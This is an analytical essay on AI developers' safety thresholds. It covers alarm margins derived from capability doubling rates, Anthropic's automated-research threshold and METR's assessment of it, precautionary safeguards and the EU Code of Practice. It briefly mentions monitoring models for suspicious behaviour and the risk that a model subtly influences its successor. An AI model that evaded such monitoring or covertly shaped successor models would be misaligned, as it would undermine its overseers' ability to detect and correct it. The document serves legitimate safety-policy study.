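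Compute has become less useful for predicting when capabilities will arrive, as more of the progress comes from post-training and tools. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead used "alert thresholds", meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability.

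Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The rule for internal models matters because a company's staff may use a model long before the public does, and with far more computing power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates the difference at roughly 10,000 times. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, recommends that safety policies require testing with several amounts of inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works), because a model may cross a threshold only when it is given more.

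### How large should the margin be?

Suppose a developer wants safeguards in place before a model's 50% time horizon reaches T hours. No major developer defines its thresholds this way, but the example shows how the margin works. If the horizon doubles every d months, tests run every i months, safeguards take b months to build, and the true horizon may be k times the measured one, the alarm should go off at a measured horizon of

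w = T / (k·2^((i + b)/d))

This covers the worst case, in which a model scores just below the warning level and the developer doesn't test again for i months. The table assumes a test every six months, three months to build the safeguards, and a measurement that may be too low by a factor of two.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
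| Growth including time to build safeguards | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| Total margin including measurement error | 4.9 times | 11.3 times |
| Warning level for a 100-hour threshold | 20.5 hours | 8.8 hours |

A developer who assumed the slower rate when the faster one was true could get no warning. If a model measured at just under 20.5 hours really had a horizon of 41 hours, the developer's best model would pass 100 hours less than five months later, before the next test. This would have been an easy mistake to make. METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported the faster rate.

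At the faster rate, testing every month would raise the warning level from 8.8 to about 23 hours, so fewer alarms would come too early. Constant testing would raise it only to 28 hours, because the safeguards would still take three months to build. If the developer built them in advance and tested monthly, the warning level could be 41 hours.

Measurement error can be much larger than a factor of two. The upper end of Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. If developers allowed for that much error, tested every six months and assumed the faster rate of progress, they would have to set the alarm for a 100-hour threshold at 3.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November 2025. If the measurements were accurate, a model at 3.2 hours would be about 18 months from the threshold. A margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty can therefore set off the alarm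 so early that people stop taking it seriously.

### A threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for models that automate AI research, since faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. The company can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

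- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

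"Double" here means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year.

This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast as usual. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

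√(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed model, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

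### What METR found at Anthropic

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automated research threshold. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought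 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

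On 5 November, METR published a broader assessment, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

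The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges extend below and above 2, so we can't tell from the index alone whether Anthropic had doubled its pace.

The figure also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less convincing, and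 including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders therefore need data on a company's unreleased models to know whether it has crossed this kind of threshold.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is exactly right, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, which alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. That would still meet Anthropic's second condition, which requires only a substantial contribution. METR also thought that other causes had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, so the cause may have changed since then.

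Much of the disagreement can't be resolved in public because Anthropic removed information that it said was confidential and could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the continued speed to AI and its analysis of what might slow progress. Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of how to accelerate research could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to guard against. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress obtain the full report.

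### Crossing a threshold by expectation

Anthropic warned investors that it might notice an acceleration too late, and just over two weeks later it declared that it had met its threshold. All the statements in the table except METR's assessment come from Anthropic's documents, as Zinner quotes them.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
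| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider that Claude Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | It declares the threshold met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

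The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Cotra had already argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The word "expect" in the policy lets a company act early. A benchmark shows what a finished model can do, and by the time a faster trend is visible across several models, the research behind them is months old. But when a company uses a forecast to decide that it has met a threshold, outsiders can check that decision only as well as they can check the forecast. METR lists Anthropic's predictions for future models among the material it could not share. Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't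 backtest the prediction or tell later whether it was wrong.

Other forecasters had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A developer whose rule was to wait for outside experts to agree would therefore probably have acted late.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. If a risk report on models past this threshold leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions, the policy requires Anthropic to show a nearly complete version to at least one external reviewer and ask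 that reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. This requirement is useful because it increases outside scrutiny just when the evidence becomes more sensitive.

### Biology offers no trend to extend

Anthropic also judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

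The doubt is reasonable because the two thresholds rest on very different evidence. For the pace of research, Anthropic has a series of scores on many models and can see the rate change. Replacing a leading weapons specialist requires several abilities, from designing an agent to testing and producing it. A model that lacks one of them may fail the whole task even if it has improved at all the others. A new model that gains the missing ability could then succeed suddenly, much as exact-match scores jump when a model gets every token right.

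Evaluators could test the steps separately and track the weakest one. But nobody can safely have a team build the weapon to check the result, so the link between the partial scores and the real danger will remain uncertain. Trials with people in real laboratories are closer to the real task, but the trial with 153 novices tested models from mid-2025 and appeared only in February 2026. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double about twice in that time.

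### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

Precautionary activation means introducing safeguards when the developer can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, even though it hasn't shown that the model is above it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It hadn't determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risks with ChatGPT agent that July.

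Under an ordinary threshold, a developer adds safeguards once tests find the ability, so a poor test delays them by missing it. A precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring safeguards until tests rule the ability out. A poor test then brings safeguards forward, so a developer that wants to avoid adding them early has a reason to improve its tests.

The rule still needs a limit, since nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every prompt and with every tool. A developer might act when a model passes all the tests that used to rule the danger out, or when the upper end of an uncertainty interval crosses the threshold. The second option would have changed the result for METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which had a central value of 1.9, below the threshold of two, but an upper end of 2.8. Without such a limit, a company could use the same evidence to call a model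 safe or dangerous, whichever was convenient.

### A duty to forecast in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of systemic risk and the safeguards for each, and to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached.

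Under the Code, developers may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, but the Code does not set a standard of accuracy. Allowing a range suits the evidence on past forecasts, which makes a single date hard to defend. However, a company could satisfy the requirement with a range too wide to guide any decision.

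Under the Code, companies should also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that people get around. The first three correspond closely to the terms in the margin formula. The formula leaves out the fourth because it assumes that the safeguards work.

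### False alarms and late warnings

Suppose p is the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, L is the harm that would follow without safeguards, e is the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent, and C is their cost. Acting is worthwhile if

p·e·L > C

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, a developer should act once p exceeds 4%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the company that estimates them also pays for the safeguards. But the formula shows why acting may be justified even when a model is probably not dangerous.

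False alarms can do harm. Filters on biology questions can block legitimate scientists, although Anthropic exempts some trusted users. Tighter security slows research, and a company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful competitors. Repeated false alarms may also make staff and governments ignore the next alarm. Late warnings can be worse because some of the harm is permanent. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a model that has already helped to train its successor may have influenced it in ways that are hard to find.

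How much evidence a developer needs before acting therefore depends on the safeguard. Keeping better records of what models do inside a company takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it makes sense even at a low probability. Halting training for months needs stronger evidence, or an agreement that competitors will do the same. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research. If it had set one at 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR's main estimate would have been enough to justify acting without an unpublished forecast, because 1.5 was the bottom of the interval.
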